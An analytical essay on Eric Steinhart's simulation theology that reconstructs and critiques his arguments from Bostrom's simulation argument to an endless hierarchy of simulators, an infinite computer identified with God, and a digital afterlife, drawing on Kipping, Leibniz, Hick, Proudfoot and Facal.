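# Eric Steinhart's simulation theology: nested simulators and a naturalistic god

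## How does Steinhart get from one simulation to an endless series of simulators?

Eric Steinhart is a metaphysician and professor of philosophy at William Paterson University who, according to the biography accompanying the talk *Eternal Progression*, believes in endless hierarchies of sets, computers and minds. In *Theological Implications of the Simulation Argument* (2010), Steinhart asked what the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument about computer simulations would mean for theology. Steinhart concluded that our universe sits at the bottom of an endless series of simulators, each running the one below, and identified God with an infinite computer beyond them all. Steinhart later rejected endless regresses of this kind and rebuilt the theory in the opposite direction, but the 2010 theology depends on the series.

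### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003. It concerns posthuman civilizations, meaning civilizations with vastly more technology than ours, and the "ancestor simulations" they might run. An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of a civilization's own evolutionary history, or a variation on it, with enough detail that the people inside are conscious and have experiences like ours. Bostrom argues that at least one of these claims is true:

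- The fraction of civilizations at our level that ever reach a posthuman stage is very close to zero.
- The fraction of posthuman civilizations with any interest in running ancestor simulations is very close to zero.
- Of all the people with our kind of experiences, the fraction living in a simulation is very close to one.

If many civilizations get that far and want to run such simulations, simulated people will far outnumber everyone else, because the available computing power is enormous. In *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020) estimate that physics would allow a kilogram of matter to perform about 10⁵⁰ operations per second, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁶. A computer with the mass of one brain, using only a billionth of what physics allows, could run 1.4 × 10²⁵ virtual brains in real time.

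The simulation hypothesis, the claim that we live in a simulation, is only one of Bostrom's three options, though people often take it to be his conclusion. He suggests that, in our present ignorance, we should give all three roughly equal credence. He has also put the probability of the hypothesis at around 20%, according to Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*. The philosopher David Chalmers has put it at roughly 25%.

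Steinhart builds mostly on some remarks near the end of Bostrom's paper. A virtual machine is a computer that exists as software on another computer, and Bostrom points out that virtual machines "can be stacked". So a simulated civilization might run simulations of its own, whose inhabitants might do the same. Bostrom also compares simulators to gods, because they made the world their creatures live in, are more intelligent than those creatures, can watch everything that happens and can override the physical laws. But these gods may have simulators of their own who could punish them. Bostrom exempts only those at "the fundamental level of reality".

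Bostrom quotes David Pearce's remark that the simulation argument is perhaps the first interesting argument for a Creator in 2,000 years. Steinhart calls that an overreaction and declines to say how strong the argument is. His 2010 paper is about what it implies. Steinhart does more or less what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, suggests for people who ask about simulations that no evidence could ever reveal: he joins the theologians, who were having that discussion long before there were computers.

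### The two rules

In his paper, Steinhart calls the simulators' universe "deeper" than ours. In his later book, he calls it "higher", which is easier to picture. Two rules define the series of simulators.

The initial rule starts with our universe, U₀, which is a software process running on a computer, H₁. That computer is in a higher universe, U₁, where Steinhart says a civilization, C₁, "presumably" built and programmed it.

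Under the successor rule, for every finite number n, if there is a universe Uₙ, there is a higher universe Uₙ₊₁ containing a computer Hₙ₊₁ that runs Uₙ, and presumably a civilization Cₙ₊₁ that built the computer. So U₁ runs on H₂ in U₂, U₂ runs on H₃ in U₃, and there is no last universe. This is the iterated simulation hypothesis. Steinhart notes that if we ever simulate universes ourselves, we move up the series and the numbers change.

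Each host universe begins before the universe it simulates and ends after it, because the host needs at least one computational step to start the simulation and at least one to end it. Steinhart also says that lifespans, computing power and intelligence increase without bound as one goes up the series of simulators. This does not follow from their increasing at every step, since the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on rises forever without reaching 1. Unbounded growth is an extra assumption, which Steinhart needs later to reach an infinite computer.

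The initial rule also overstates the simulation argument, which Steinhart says "entails" the existence of H₁. The argument does not entail this, because it leaves open the possibility that no civilization ever runs an ancestor simulation. An endnote in the same paper states Bostrom's three options correctly. On a charitable reading, Steinhart is assuming that our universe is a simulation and working out what follows.

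Steinhart gives two reasons for thinking the series is endless. First, any finite number of levels would be arbitrary, because there would be no reason to have n levels rather than n + 1. Second, whatever reasoning applies to our universe "surely applies with equal force" to the universe simulating it.

### Does the reasoning carry over to the simulators?

The complaint about arbitrariness is the weaker of these, I think most readers would agree.

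A finite number of levels looks arbitrary only as long as nobody can explain it, and simulations might stop at some level for ordinary reasons. No one is puzzled that Steinhart's series ends with us on the lower side, because we have not built the machines to run such simulations.

Steinhart's argument relies more on parity, but Bostrom's count does not directly support it. Bostrom's conclusion is about people with our kind of experiences, and the simulators are instead posthumans who run simulations. To show that they too are probably simulated, one would have to count beings like them.

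A model from the astronomer David Kipping makes this possible. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, imagines one unsimulated base civilization that runs some number of simulated universes. Each of those has a certain probability of running the same number again, and so on down to a last generation. Suppose, for illustration, that the number is 1,000 and the probability is one in ten. If there is only one generation of simulations, then 1,000 universes out of 1,001 are simulations, and people who know nothing else should bet that they live in one. But only the base universe contains simulators, so simulators who applied our reasoning to themselves would always be wrong.

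If a hundred of the simulated universes run simulations too, then 101 universes contain simulators, and all but one of them are simulations. On Kipping's assumptions, the chance that a universe containing simulators is the base universe shrinks towards zero as the nesting gets deeper. This is some help to Steinhart, because it means that simulators could have excellent grounds for suspecting that they are simulated too. But they have those grounds only if the nesting already goes several levels deep, which is part of what Steinhart is trying to show. Bostrom thinks that discovering a lab running billions of simulations would make it likely that the discoverer is simulated, but the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper *Simulation Expectation* calls the situation unclear, partly because most simulations probably do not contain simulations of their own.

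Even where parity holds, it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Steinhart draws. He moves from the plausibility that our universe is a simulation to the "equal plausibility" that every universe is one. But a claim can be likely to hold for each member of a group without holding for all of them. Each ticket in a large lottery will probably lose, yet one wins. Similarly, every simulator in Kipping's model has reason to suspect that there is a higher simulator, but the model still has a base reality that nobody simulates.

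Plausibility falls quickly as levels are added. Suppose, for illustration, that each universe has a one-in-three chance of running on a computer in a higher one, independently of the others. The chance of at least two levels above us is one in nine, the chance of at least ten is about 1 in 59,000, and the chance of an endless series is zero. Even at 99% per level, the chance of at least a thousand levels is about 1 in 23,000, and the chance of an endless series is still zero.

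Steinhart could fairly object to the assumption that the levels are independent. The existence of one level may make the next more likely, and if each further level is more certain than the last, the endless series can keep a substantial probability. For example, if the first step has a one-in-three chance of holding, and the chance of failure is one in four at the second step and halves at each step after that, the whole series has a probability of about 19%. Steinhart does ask for "a more general principle" covering all universes at once, which would link the levels in this way. But that principle needs a separate argument, which Bostrom's headcount does not supply.

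### Running out of computing power

There is also a physical objection: running a simulation takes resources. The physicist Sean Carroll's post *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016), on the blog Preposterous Universe, discusses the point that a simulated civilization cannot have as much computing power as the civilization simulating it. Kipping builds this into the model. The base civilization divides its resources among its simulations, and each simulation must use some of its share on the world around its inhabitants, so every generation has fewer resources than the one above. Since the base presumably has finite resources, there must be a last generation.

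The limit can come within a few generations. If a base computer performs 10⁵⁰ operations per second and every civilization divides its power among 1,000 simulations, each simulation in the twelfth generation has at most 10¹⁴ operations per second. By Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's figure, that is too few to run one brain in real time. Slower simulations would need fewer operations per second, but their hosts would have to wait longer. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard argue that the number of levels stays finite even in an infinite universe, because each simulation is finite and its power eventually falls below what a complex civilization needs.

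They also find that nesting makes it less likely that we are simulated, although one would expect simulations within simulations to add to the number of simulated people. When simulated people run powerful computers, their hosts have to supply the computing power, which leaves less for simulating more people. On Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's assumptions, the simulated share of the population most likely ends up under half.

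Kipping gets a ceiling of one half by another route. Kipping merges Bostrom's two pessimistic options into a single hypothesis, that nobody runs such simulations, and gives it the same starting probability as the hypothesis that somebody does. If nobody does, we are certainly in the base universe. If somebody does, and there are N simulated universes, our chance of being in the base is 1/(N + 1). Averaging the two gives

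P(base) = 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1)),

which is always more than one half. So the chance that we are simulated stays below 50%, however many simulations there are. Much of this comes from the starting probabilities. Had Kipping given each of Bostrom's three options a third, the ceiling would have been one third. Kipping adds that the odds would change drastically if we began producing such simulations ourselves, since we would then know that somebody does.

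John B. O. Mitchell is harsher, calling the statistical arguments for a simulated world naive in *We are probably not Sims* (*Science and Christian Belief*, April 2020). Mitchell says that they take no account of Ockham's razor, the principle of positing no more than an explanation requires, or of possibilities other than a base reality and a simulation. Mitchell's main objection is that no computer in our universe could simulate a similar cosmos in fine detail. A simulating universe would therefore have to differ greatly from its simulation in size and information content, which Mitchell says makes serious analysis of the simulation argument extremely difficult.

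Ockham's razor seems to be a serious problem for anyone who posits infinitely many universes. Steinhart could answer that a single rule describes the whole series, and that we should apply the razor to kinds of things before applying it to instances. This answer is reasonable if the rule has independent support, but it does not make the rule any more likely to be true.

Steinhart wrote a decade before Kipping and Mitchell, but the 2010 paper contains the materials for a better reply to objections about computing power. These limits all apply downward from a base universe with finite resources, and Steinhart's series has no such base. Every universe in the series has finitely many levels below it and endlessly many above, each more powerful than the last, and each computer has to support only the finite stack beneath it. Steinhart and Kipping agree that a host must be more powerful than its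 guest, but Kipping counts down from a finite base until the power runs out, while Steinhart counts up from our universe through ever more powerful hosts.

The reply works as a defence, because Kipping has shown that the levels must end if there is a base with finite power, and Steinhart denies that such a base exists. But he has to support that denial with the arguments from arbitrariness and parity, and both have gaps.

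Harris argues that a civilization that might itself be simulated has a reason not to simulate anyone, because its simulations could overload the computer it runs on, or prompt its own simulators to shut it down before that happens. If this reasoning is sound for any posthuman civilization, Harris says, it is sound for every one. This is Steinhart's own parity principle, but here it leads to a world with hardly any simulations. The danger remains even if the series has no base, since every numbered computer in Steinhart's series is finite and the simulations it runs could overload it.

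Another question is whether the simulators share our physics. Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that a universe like ours could not simulate a similar one. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* objects that this misses the basic premise of Bostrom's hypothesis, and Kipping points out that if we are simulated, the physics we know may be local to the simulation and give us no information about the universe above. Steinhart can use this reply, but it weakens his argument, because the less the higher universe resembles ours, the less reason there is to think that what holds for us holds for its inhabitants.

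More recent mathematical work allows for endless chains of simulations. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, treats universes as computers and uses a theorem about programs that can reproduce themselves to prove that we could be a simulation running on a computer of our own. The Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) reports that Wolpert's work also shows that a simulated universe need not be computationally weaker than its host, and that infinite chains of simulated universes are mathematically consistent.

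So Kipping's premise for cutting the series short, that a guest cannot match its host, is not mathematically necessary. But the same premise keeps Steinhart's series from looping back on itself. If a guest can match its host, our universe might simulate the universe that simulates it. Each would then run on a computer in the other, which would satisfy the successor rule with only two universes. Steinhart can rule this out by insisting that a host always begins earlier and ends later than its guest, but that is a claim about time in universes we know nothing about.

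## How does an endless series of simulators lead to a God?

If the series of simulators goes on forever, every computer in it has an explanation, because a civilization one level up built it. Steinhart also wants to explain why the whole series exists, and he proposes an infinite computer beyond all the finite ones. He had already described such a hierarchy in *Infinitely Complex Machines* (Steinhart, 2007), but admitted that he had given no argument for it and thought it "far from clear that any serious argument can be given". Three years later he offered one, the Computational Argument.

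### Leibniz's geometry book

Many arguments for a first cause begin by ruling out endless chains. In Steinhart's summary of Thomas Aquinas's Second Way, every event has an earlier cause, the chain of causes cannot go back to infinity, and so there is a first cause, which is God. Steinhart cannot argue like this, since his own chain has no end, so he turns to an argument that allows for endless chains. Leibniz (1697), in *The Ultimate Origin of Things*, imagines a geometry book that has always existed, each copy made from an earlier one. Leibniz looks for the sufficient reason of the books, meaning a complete explanation of why they exist and are as they are, and cannot find it anywhere in the series. Steinhart puts computers in place of the books:

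| Step | Leibniz's books | Steinhart's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Neither any single thing nor the whole series of things contains the sufficient reason for its existence. | The same. |
| Supposition | A geometry book has always existed, and every copy comes from an earlier copy. | There is an endless series of finite computers, and a higher one simulates each of them. |
| What the series explains | The earlier copy accounts for the present one, but going back never completes the explanation. | The higher computer accounts for the lower one, but going up never completes the explanation. |
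| What remains | Why have there been any such books, and why these? | Why have there been any finite computers, and why these? |
| Conclusion | The reason lies outside the series, in a God who exists necessarily. | The best explanation of the series is an infinite computer, which is God. |

Steinhart calls the infinite computer Hω. The symbol ω (omega) stands for the first number after all the finite ones.

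He thinks the two arguments have the same structure, but they differ in the last row. Leibniz says that the reason for the world must lie in something infinite, eternal and metaphysically necessary, meaning that its essence includes existence. Otherwise we could ask why it exists too. Steinhart keeps the infinity but leaves out the necessity, so we can still ask why a computer exists, however large it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmological Argument*, Leibniz held that every fact has a sufficient reason. By that principle, the existence of Hω would need a reason too.

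Hω also does not obviously explain why these finite computers exist and not others. According to Steinhart's 2007 paper, an infinite mind can simulate every possible finite universe in exact detail. The power of Hω is therefore compatible with any series, and to explain this one we would need to know what Hω chooses to run and why.

Steinhart explains God with an idea from the philosopher John Leslie, who argues that the world exists because it should, and that some principles of value can bring things into existence by themselves. In Steinhart's version the creative value is "interestingness", which is "sufficient for itself and for all other things". He concedes that this could collapse into triviality, but says it is no worse than other theories with a self-justifying God. Even if that is right, a value that can create things unaided could create the endless series of finite computers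 directly, and the infinite computer would not be needed to explain them.

Another way to get the necessity is an ontological argument, which tries to show that God exists from the idea of God alone. Steinhart (2017), in *Digital Afterlives*, gives one on behalf of "digitalists", his name for people who use computational ideas to think about souls, gods and life after death. In this argument, the possible forms of computers are mathematical objects ranked by greatness, with one greatest form at the top. Any form that has a real instance is greater than any form that has none. Some forms have instances, so if the greatest form had none, they would be greater than it, which is a contradiction. This argument would not need the series of simulators. But it assumes that there is a greatest form of computer, and there may be none, just as there is no greatest number. In the same chapter Steinhart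 rejects the parallel assumption about universes, because he thinks it more likely that every possible universe has better ones above it.

### Does the series need an explanation?

David Hume would have objected to the argument before the last row of the table. *The Hume–Edwards Principle* (Cain, 2008) begins from a passage in which Hume says that each part of an endless chain is caused by the part before it, and asks, "Where then is the difficulty?" Hume thought that uniting the parts into a whole is an arbitrary act of the mind, like uniting several counties into one kingdom, so on his view an explanation of every computer in the series also explains the series.

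The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2013) thinks this is surely wrong. Suppose a cannonball has always been in flight. Its motion at each moment explains its motion a moment later, but we can still ask why it has always been moving. That seems to me a good question that the chain does not answer, though it may not have an answer. In *Heavenly Computation*, a critical notice of Steinhart's later book, Proudfoot (2016) points out that many philosophers follow Hume and Bertrand Russell in denying that it makes sense to ask why there is something rather than nothing.

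Billon (2021), in *Are Infinite Explanations Self-Explanatory?*, defends Hume's claim against the example of the books, though only for certain cases. Steinhart's computers may be a better case for Hume than the books are, because simulators decide what goes into their simulations, a difference Steinhart does not discuss. The books are puzzling because the text passes unchanged from copy to copy, and no copyist ever decides what goes into it. If the people of U₁ designed our physics, they explain why we have this physics in a way that no earlier copy explains the contents of a geometry book. But they do not explain why there are any simulators at all, and Steinhart needs an answer to that question.

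### How powerful is the infinite computer?

Steinhart extrapolates the properties of Hω from those of the finite computers. Higher computers have more memory and speed, so Hω has infinite memory and speed. That makes it more powerful than a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, which has unlimited memory but completes only finitely many steps in any finite time.

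He therefore compares God to an accelerating Turing machine, which does each step in half the time of the last. The first step takes 1/2 second, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and n steps take 1 − 1/2ⁿ seconds. This total is always less than one second, so after one second the machine has completed infinitely many steps. Such a machine could test Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, by going through all the even numbers. It could also determine, for every ordinary program, whether the program will ever stop, which no ordinary Turing machine can do. It would run the program at accelerating speed, make a mark if the program stopped, and check for the mark after one second.

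Some of these machines have no natural final state. In his 2007 paper, Steinhart describes one that writes a 1 in a cell, changes it to 0, changes it back, and so on, faster and faster. The steps do not determine what is in the cell after one second, so Steinhart adds a rule that the machine ends with a blank tape.

Steinhart needs an extra rule for the simulators too, because a series can have a mathematical limit without anything existing there. If fence posts stand 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 of a metre along a line, and so on for ever, their positions have a limit at one metre, but there need not be a post there. Set theory, the mathematical theory of collections, includes a number that comes after all the finite numbers, but this doesn't show that a computer exists at that position in the series. To claim that one does, Steinhart depends entirely on the argument that the series needs an explanation.

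The extrapolation also requires the assumption of unbounded growth. This assumption is safe for memory, because memory comes in whole bits and must grow by at least one bit at every level. But if speed never exceeds some limit, the extrapolation yields only a machine with infinite memory and finite speed, such as a universal Turing machine.

His case for an everlasting God has the same problem. Each host starts at least one computational step before its guest, and Steinhart extrapolates from this to a God with no beginning. But the higher computers are faster, so their steps may be shorter. If H₁ starts half a second before our universe, H₂ a quarter of a second before H₁, H₃ an eighth of a second before H₂, and so on, then every computer in the endless series starts less than a second before our universe, and a computer that starts one second before our universe is older than all of them.

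### Why God is not physical

Under the last of Steinhart's rules, the Final Rule, God is hardware to everything but is not software running on anything. H₁ is hardware to our universe, but it is also software because it is part of U₁, which runs on H₂. The same is true of every numbered computer. Only Hω runs on no other computer, and Steinhart calls it "pure hardware".

Steinhart holds that a universe in the series is physical because a computer produces it by running an algorithm, so he associates being physical with being software. Since God is not software, Steinhart infers that God is not physical but a pure mind whose thoughts generate all physical complexity.

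The inference is weak. Even if everything simulated is physical, it does not follow that only simulated things are, and most people would call the hardware the physical part of a computer. Steinhart also says that each higher universe is "more richly physical" than the one below. He concludes that God is infinitely powerful and intelligent because power and intelligence increase up the series, so by the same reasoning God should be infinitely physical.

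It is also unclear how God runs anything. No number comes just before ω, so Hω has no immediate guest, and infinitely many computers lie between it and any universe in the series. Steinhart says God "ultimately" runs each universe. In the 2007 paper, the limit computer simulates the whole series, and he probably needs the same idea here.

A medieval distinction between two kinds of causal chain, which Steinhart describes in an endnote, might help his argument. A chain of parents and children can go back forever, because parents need not still be acting when their children have children. A chain cannot go back forever if all its causes must act at once, as when a man pushes a stick that pushes a stone. Steinhart says that nested computers form both kinds of chain, since a host must start its guest and also keep it running. On the medieval view, an endless stack of hosts with nothing beyond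 it could not run. That would be a reason to believe in Hω that does not depend on Leibniz, although Steinhart does not use it and modern readers may not accept the medieval rule.

### Designers and degrees of perfection

Steinhart builds a design argument in the same way. In his summary of Aquinas's Fifth Way, anything with complex internal structure has an intelligent designer, so our universe has one, and we call that designer God. If we live in a simulation, the last step is wrong, because our designer is only the civilization C₁. But C₁ has a more intelligent designer, C₂, and so on. For Steinhart, God is the limit of this series of designers, and is infinitely intelligent and has no designer.

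The premise about complexity is a problem at the top of the series, since a mind with infinite memory would seem to be very complex. Steinhart could reply that God is a "pure unity", as he says when discussing hardware, but it is hard to see how something without internal structure could be a computer. He also begins with civilizations and ends with a single mind. He says that a higher civilization looks like a single mind to a lower one, but it could look like a single mind without being one.

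Steinhart uses the ranking of designers to adapt another old argument, found in Augustine, Anselm and Aquinas, which arranges things by degrees of perfection with God at the top. For Steinhart, one computer is more perfect than another if it can simulate the other but the other cannot simulate it. This definition makes the obscure idea of degrees of perfection precise, and it works well for finite computers, because a small memory cannot hold the complete state of a much larger one.

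However, it does not separate universal Turing machines. Any of them can do whatever any other can, as Steinhart (2003) says in *Supermachines and Superminds*. So none is more perfect than another, even if one runs a billion times faster. An accelerating machine ranks above them because it can compute things that they cannot. But any computers above Hω must be able to compute things that Hω cannot, and extra speed or memory may not be enough for that.

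The ranking also does not guarantee that there is only one God. In the 2003 paper, Steinhart discusses "Absolute Minds", the most powerful minds possible, and says that if there are several, they are exact mental copies of one another.

The ranking also leaves out goodness. Leibniz imagines a critic who accuses him of confusing greatness with moral goodness, and he answers that moral perfection is simply the perfection of minds. Steinhart would need a similar answer, since a computer that can simulate every other computer need not be good.

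Steinhart (2014) restates the theory in sections 58 to 61 of *Your Digital Afterlives*, in chapter V. He now calls the infinite computer "the Deity" and the step from the finite computers to the infinite one "the infinite engine argument". Proudfoot quotes descriptions of the Deity as an infinite, everlasting, self-programming computer, so its main properties have not changed. But by the end of the chapter Steinhart is looking for a replacement because of problems with the regress.

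### Beyond the first infinity

The 2010 paper moves God beyond level ω. Ordinals are numbers that mark positions in an order, and they continue past ω with ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then another limit after all of those. Every ordinal has a next one, and every endlessly rising series of ordinals has an ordinal after it.

Steinhart puts a civilization at every ordinal and God beyond them all, at Ω, the collection of all the ordinals. Ω acts like a number that comes after every ordinal, but it cannot be an ordinal, because then it would come after itself. Mathematicians call it a proper class, a collection too large to be a set.

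Steinhart presents this as an easy extension, in answer to the complaint that ω is not a very big infinity and that a God at that level would be rather weak. But it also overturns his earlier conclusion, because a computer at level ω + 1 runs Hω, which makes Hω software, so the Final Rule no longer applies to it. The 2007 paper already had a computer at ω + 1. Steinhart's complaint about arbitrariness also supports continuing past ω, since it applies equally to stopping there.

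Ω seems a better place to stop, because there is no ordinal Ω + 1, though Steinhart may only have run out of labels and there could still be more simulators. In 2003 he wrote that he did not know whether anything lay above the endless series of ever more powerful machines. He was inclined to think something did, by analogy with Ω, but he placed God higher still, above even the Absolute Minds.

Steinhart could reply that we should not expect a full account of anything at this level. He says that proper classes are "beyond logic" and that we can say very little about them except that they exist. For any description F, God is analogous to an F but is not one, so God is analogous to a mind but is not a mind.

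This goes too far, because mathematicians prove theorems about proper classes, and Steinhart relies on an axiomatic theory of them to introduce Ω. The appeal to mystery would also undermine his conclusion. If no description is literally true of God, then God is neither a computer nor the sufficient reason for the other computers. The appeal also conflicts with Steinhart's description of God, a page earlier, as "an absolutely powerful and intelligent mind".

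His more positive suggestion is a reflection principle. In set theory, this is roughly the claim that any true statement about the whole universe of sets is also true within some smaller part of it. In Steinhart's version, if God has a certain computational power, some lesser computer that God simulates has it too, so we could learn something about God from lesser computers.

The principle needs restricting, though. God can simulate every computer below Ω. If a lesser computer could do the same, it could simulate the computers above it, which Steinhart's ranking does not allow. A weaker version, on which some lesser computer can simulate every computer below itself, avoids the contradiction. But the more of God's powers the lesser computers share, the weaker the reason to think that God alone needs no explanation.

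### Closer to Plotinus than to Christianity

Steinhart thinks his theology has more in common with Neoplatonism than with Christianity. In Neoplatonism, the ancient philosophy of Plotinus and Proclus, all things flow from a single source, the One, and become less real the further they are from it. Each level in Steinhart's hierarchy likewise produces the one below, which is virtual relative to it, as software is to hardware. A level's number measures its creative power. We are at level 0, where that power runs out unless we simulate universes ourselves. The One is also beyond being and thought, much as Steinhart's God at Ω is beyond description.

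In Steinhart's theology, C₁ made our world, whereas in Christianity God did. Steinhart's God supports the whole hierarchy, but our immediate creators are finite beings with creators of their own. Drob (2023), in *Are you praying to a videogame God?*, also argues that the simulation hypothesis raises problems for the traditional idea of a personal, omnipotent creator.

The match with Neoplatonism is also imperfect. For Plotinus, Intellect comes first from the One, and the rest follows in order. In Steinhart's hierarchy, no level comes directly below God, because no ordinal comes just before Ω. The One also produces things without deciding to, as the sun gives off light, whereas Steinhart's civilizations build computers and program them.

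## What would the simulators do with us after death, and why would they allow suffering?

If a computer runs our universe, it can record everything that happens here. Bostrom remarks that simulators could reward or punish people after death, and Steinhart's 2010 paper describes how they might do it. The computer stores your whole biography while you are alive. After you die, the simulators can use that record to re-create you, either in another simulation or with an artificial body in their own world.

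### A series of lives

If the simulators give you a body in their own world, U₁, the process can repeat. U₁ runs on a computer in U₂ that also records your new life, so the people of U₂ can resurrect you when you die again. Each resurrection moves you up a level, to a world that Steinhart considers more real and closer to God. Each host universe outlasts the one it simulates, so U₁ will still exist when you first die, though the civilization there that built the computer running your universe may not.

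Steinhart compares this to a theory from the philosopher of religion John Hick, whose *Death and Eternal Life* appeared in 1976. Hick thought the purpose of human life is to move towards divine perfection, and that the path is too long to travel in one step. He therefore proposed "a plurality of lives in a plurality of worlds", with death dividing one life from the next as sleep divides our days. Each life has its own tasks and chances of success and failure. Hick started from the Christian doctrine of resurrection, but Steinhart finds the result more like the Neoplatonic idea that the self returns to God.

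Proudfoot thinks Steinhart exaggerates the resemblance to Hick's account. Hick's God makes an exact replica of the dead person in what seems to be an ordinary physical world, and Proudfoot doubts that a digital copy is the same kind of thing as a human being. This is a good objection to an afterlife inside one of our own computers, but it is weaker against resurrection in U₁. If we are already simulated, a body in U₁ is at least as physical as our present bodies.

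The climb is odder than Steinhart suggests, because going up one level at a time would never bring you to the infinite computer. After a thousand resurrections you would be at level 1,000 and more powerful, but there would still be an endless series of levels between you and it, just as there is today. God could bring you all the way up, but God could do that now. Steinhart therefore needs something like Hick's reason for going slowly, which is that people can approach perfection only in stages.

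### Why would anyone simulate us?

Steinhart looks for the simulators' purpose in two ways. First, he treats our universe as an artefact and asks what it seems designed to produce. He counts a universe as finely tuned for something if that thing is common there but would be rare if the universe's basic features were slightly different. He disagrees with the many writers who say that our universe is finely tuned for life, because we have little evidence that life is common, and because a slight change would probably make everything complex rare, living or not. He concludes that our universe is tuned for the evolution of complexity, and that the best explanation is a designer who values it.

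By that definition, though, our universe is tuned for many things. Stars, for example, are common, and if small changes would make all complex things rare, they would presumably make stars rare too. So perhaps the designers wanted to make stars, and we are a by-product of that.

Steinhart also reasons from our own simulations, which we typically make for science or entertainment. Everything that happens here has value as knowledge if the simulators are scientists, or as drama if they are an audience. Steinhart groups complexity, knowledge and dramatic beauty as "interestingness", the value he also uses to explain God.

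This leads him to an aesthetic theodicy, which justifies the world, including its evils, as one might justify a work of art. He traces the idea from Plotinus through Augustine and Leibniz to Nietzsche, who thought nothing else could justify existence.

Interestingness may explain why simulators would allow suffering, but it hardly justifies their doing so. Nobody really dies in a stage tragedy. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, imagines a god who is an artist and insists that the work requires the Holocaust, and another who is a scientist and treats us as laboratory animals. These gods have the two motives that Steinhart proposes, but Schwitzgebel presents the gods as examples of cruelty and indifference. He also argues that the world's evils would be worse if we lived in a simulation, just as it is worse for a child to die by murder or neglect than by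 an accident nobody could foresee.

In the 2010 paper, interestingness also affects who gets an afterlife. We are more likely to keep records of exceptional people, so Steinhart expects the simulators to do the same. He takes the advice "Lead an interesting life!" from the economist Robin Hanson's work on how to live in a simulation, adding that this does not mean living stupidly or without compassion. On this view, nobody can count on resurrection, and some of the unluckiest people have the worst prospects, such as a baby who dies after a day and leaves hardly any record.

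### The virtuous engineers

In *Your Digital Afterlives*, four years later, the simulators are engineers of "superhuman benevolence" who save everyone. Steinhart's argument for their virtue, as Proudfoot sets it out, has four steps:

1. To build such advanced technology, a society needs long-term stability and rational purpose.
2. For those, it needs social harmony.
3. For social harmony, it needs virtuous individuals in a virtuous organization.
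4. So the engineers are virtuous, and they will design worlds in which other persons flourish.

In his summary of the book, Steinhart adds that the engineers have a duty to promote any persons who evolve in their simulation, which means re-creating them in the engineers' own universe. The engineers know they have this duty because they are rational and recognize the value of rational life, and they fulfill it because they are moral.

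The last of the four steps is the weakest, because harmony within a society mainly shows how its members treat one another. The Romans sustained a large and technically accomplished state for centuries and kept slaves throughout. In *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, Facal (2024) offers a way to fill this gap, arguing that members of a cooperative species must be altruistic towards their partners, and that they extend this concern to more beings over time. The evidence is human history, including the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the protection of animals. A civilization with an even longer history of cooperation would probably care about the conscious beings in its simulations.

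That is still a trend in one species. Proudfoot objects that people who expect superhuman minds to save us are attributing human attitudes to very different beings, who may find those attitudes primitive. Steinhart has considered the worry that simulators might care about us as little as we care about insects. He answers that it is rational to choose the best, and so to want the lives of rational beings to continue in the best way. But someone can agree that a thing would be best and still not do it.

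Steinhart's own example of promotion also gives little support to a duty to promote everyone. Engineers have used genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection, to breed digital organisms and then build robots from the designs. But they build the designs that work well and abandon the rest, which is closer to the selective afterlife Steinhart described in 2010.

Proudfoot also mentions that engineers might save us for fear that simulators higher up would punish them if they didn't. In an endless series of simulators, everyone has someone above them to fear. But if fear is the only motive, nobody at any level cares about us for our own sake, and it is hard to see why simulators would punish neglect of us rather than something else.

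Steinhart describes the simulators as wanting an interesting world and also as virtuous beings who save everyone, and the two descriptions are hard to combine. Wanting an interesting world would explain why they allow suffering, but such simulators may not bother to save us, and it is hard to see why virtuous ones would make a world like this. If they made it because it was interesting, promoting us afterwards to make up for the suffering would not make them virtuous, just as a scientist who gave children cancer for an experiment would not become virtuous by curing them later. To be virtuous, the simulators would need to have allowed the suffering for the sake of something very important that they had no better way of getting.

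Facal uses the simulators' benevolence to argue that they probably do not exist. They would know about our suffering and be able to prevent it, so if they were also good, they would not have made this world. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we start with a one-in-three chance of being simulated and are 90% sure that any simulators would be benevolent. Suppose the chance of a world with this much suffering is 5% if there are benevolent simulators, and 50% if the simulators are callous or there are none. Given the suffering, the chance that we are simulated falls from 33% to about 9%. Even if we are simulated, the chance that our simulators are benevolent falls from 90% to 47%. Steinhart's promotion theory requires both that we are simulated and that the simulators are good, and the suffering is evidence against both.

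Facal considers several reasons the simulators might allow suffering. Perhaps a single malevolent person runs our universe, but Facal doubts that one person would have the resources. Perhaps the simulators cannot intervene once the program is running, but then they could have programmed it to stop if the suffering became unbearable. A reviewer pointed out that we may not have reached that point. Or perhaps the simulators learn something from us that prevents even more suffering in their own world. Facal has no definitive answer to this possibility, but suggests that they could have used inhabitants who feel nothing.

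Proudfoot's point about motives applies to Facal as well as to Steinhart. If we cannot tell what superhuman minds would want, we have no reason to expect promotion, but we also cannot infer much from the fact that they have not stopped our suffering.

### Would the promoted person be you?

Promotion benefits you only if the person the engineers re-create is you, or close enough. In the 2010 paper, Steinhart quotes the philosopher Bruce Reichenbach, whose re-created person takes up life "where the deceased left off". That would be a poor start for someone who died at ninety with dementia. In the book, the engineers use the record of your whole life, "in full biomolecular detail". They compress this four-dimensional object, with time as the fourth dimension, into a three-dimensional body that begins a new life.

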